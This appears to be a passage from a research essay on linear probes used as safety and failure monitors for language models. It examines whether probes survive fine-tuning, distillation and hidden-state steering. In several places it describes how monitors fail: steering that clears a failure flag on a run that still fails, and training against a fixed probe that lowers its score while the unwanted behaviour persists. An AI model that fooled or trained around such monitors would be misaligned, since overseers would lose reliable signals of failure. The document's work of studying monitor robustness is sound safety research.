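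Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found that probes rank prompts about as well after a model is trained further. Instruction tuning and distillation (here, training on the written reasoning of a stronger model) rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. But when he applied the old probes to the new models, their AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation alone determined the loss, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. The angle therefore doesn't reliably predict how much separation a probe will lose, which is another reason to be cautious about the temperature calculation. However, Liu's cosine of 0.41 corresponds to a much larger angle, about 66°.

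Failure probes may be harder to maintain than probes that detect harmful prompts. Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. Those prompts stay harmless after a model update, but the new model may get questions wrong that the old model got right, so someone would have to grade its answers before resetting a failure monitor in the same way.

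Shire and Kim describe more direct evidence from a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training mostly shifted the probes' scores by a constant, which preserved their ranking but made the stated probabilities inaccurate. The study also shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can restore accurate probabilities after every update. This makes sense for an entangled signal, because a higher average score could mean either that the model has improved or that the scale has shifted.

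Little is known about how well failure probes hold up under new conditions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses internal signals to check reasoning, leaves open whether its probe would remain valid with a new dataset, a different numerical precision or a different limit on answer length, and whether a small labelled sample would be enough to repair it if not. A probe used as a training target may stop tracking failure altogether. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when a probe stays fixed during training, its score can improve while the unwanted behaviour persists.

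### Monitoring a steered model

Steering can also corrupt a monitor. Adding αv to the state changes the monitor's score by α(w·v), whether or not it changes the answer. In world A, where steering clears the flag but leaves the answer wrong, the probe's failure probability falls from 0.993 to 0.007 on a run that still fails. If a gate steers only the failed runs, every run has e = 0 afterward and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. In world B, steering corrects the answers, so the lower failure probability is accurate.

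In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of interference in real models. They trained a small network to edit the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which raised its accuracy on a reasoning benchmark from 50.8% to 72.5%. They also used a fixed direction to detect whether a prompt contained enough information to answer the question, so that the model could abstain if it didn't. On a second benchmark, the edit lowered that direction's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.836, although the network's training had not targeted the direction. AUROC fell less in larger models, by 0.031 with 3 billion parameters and 0.016 with 7 billion.

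Luo and colleagues partly restored the reading by training another small network to reconstruct the unedited state from the edited one. This needed no labels and raised the AUROC to 0.888, recovering 63% of the drop. Running the model a second time without the edit avoids the interference entirely but doubles the compute.

Neither remedy fully solves the problem for a failure monitor. The edit can change whether the answer is right, but not whether the prompt contains enough information. A monitor that reads the unedited state can at best predict whether the original answer would have been wrong. This helps decide whether to intervene, but checking whether the intervention worked would require a monitor trained on edited runs.

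### Could entanglement protect a signal?

An entangled signal might also have the advantage of being harder to lose by accident during further training. If erasing a signal lowers accuracy, training that maintains accuracy has to preserve whatever the task needs from it. Nothing in world A depends on the flag, so training could remove it without changing any answers. In world B, training can't remove the task coordinate unless the model finds another way to solve the task.

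This is a conjecture, and none of the studies described here tests it. Even if it is true, the probe could stop working while the information remains in the model. Training could move the task coordinate to another direction, where only a new probe would find it. Training could also remove exactly the failures that the signal detects. If every run in world B reached t = 2, the only remaining failures would have other causes, such as misread numbers, and the probe would miss them all.

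To test the conjecture, researchers could take several directions that predict failure equally well but lower the model's accuracy by different amounts when erased. They would then fine-tune the model on an unrelated task and measure the AUROC of both the old probes and newly trained ones. If the conjecture is right, the new probes should recover the signals whose erasure lowers accuracy most more often than they recover the others. The old probes' scores would show whether a deployed monitor would benefit too.
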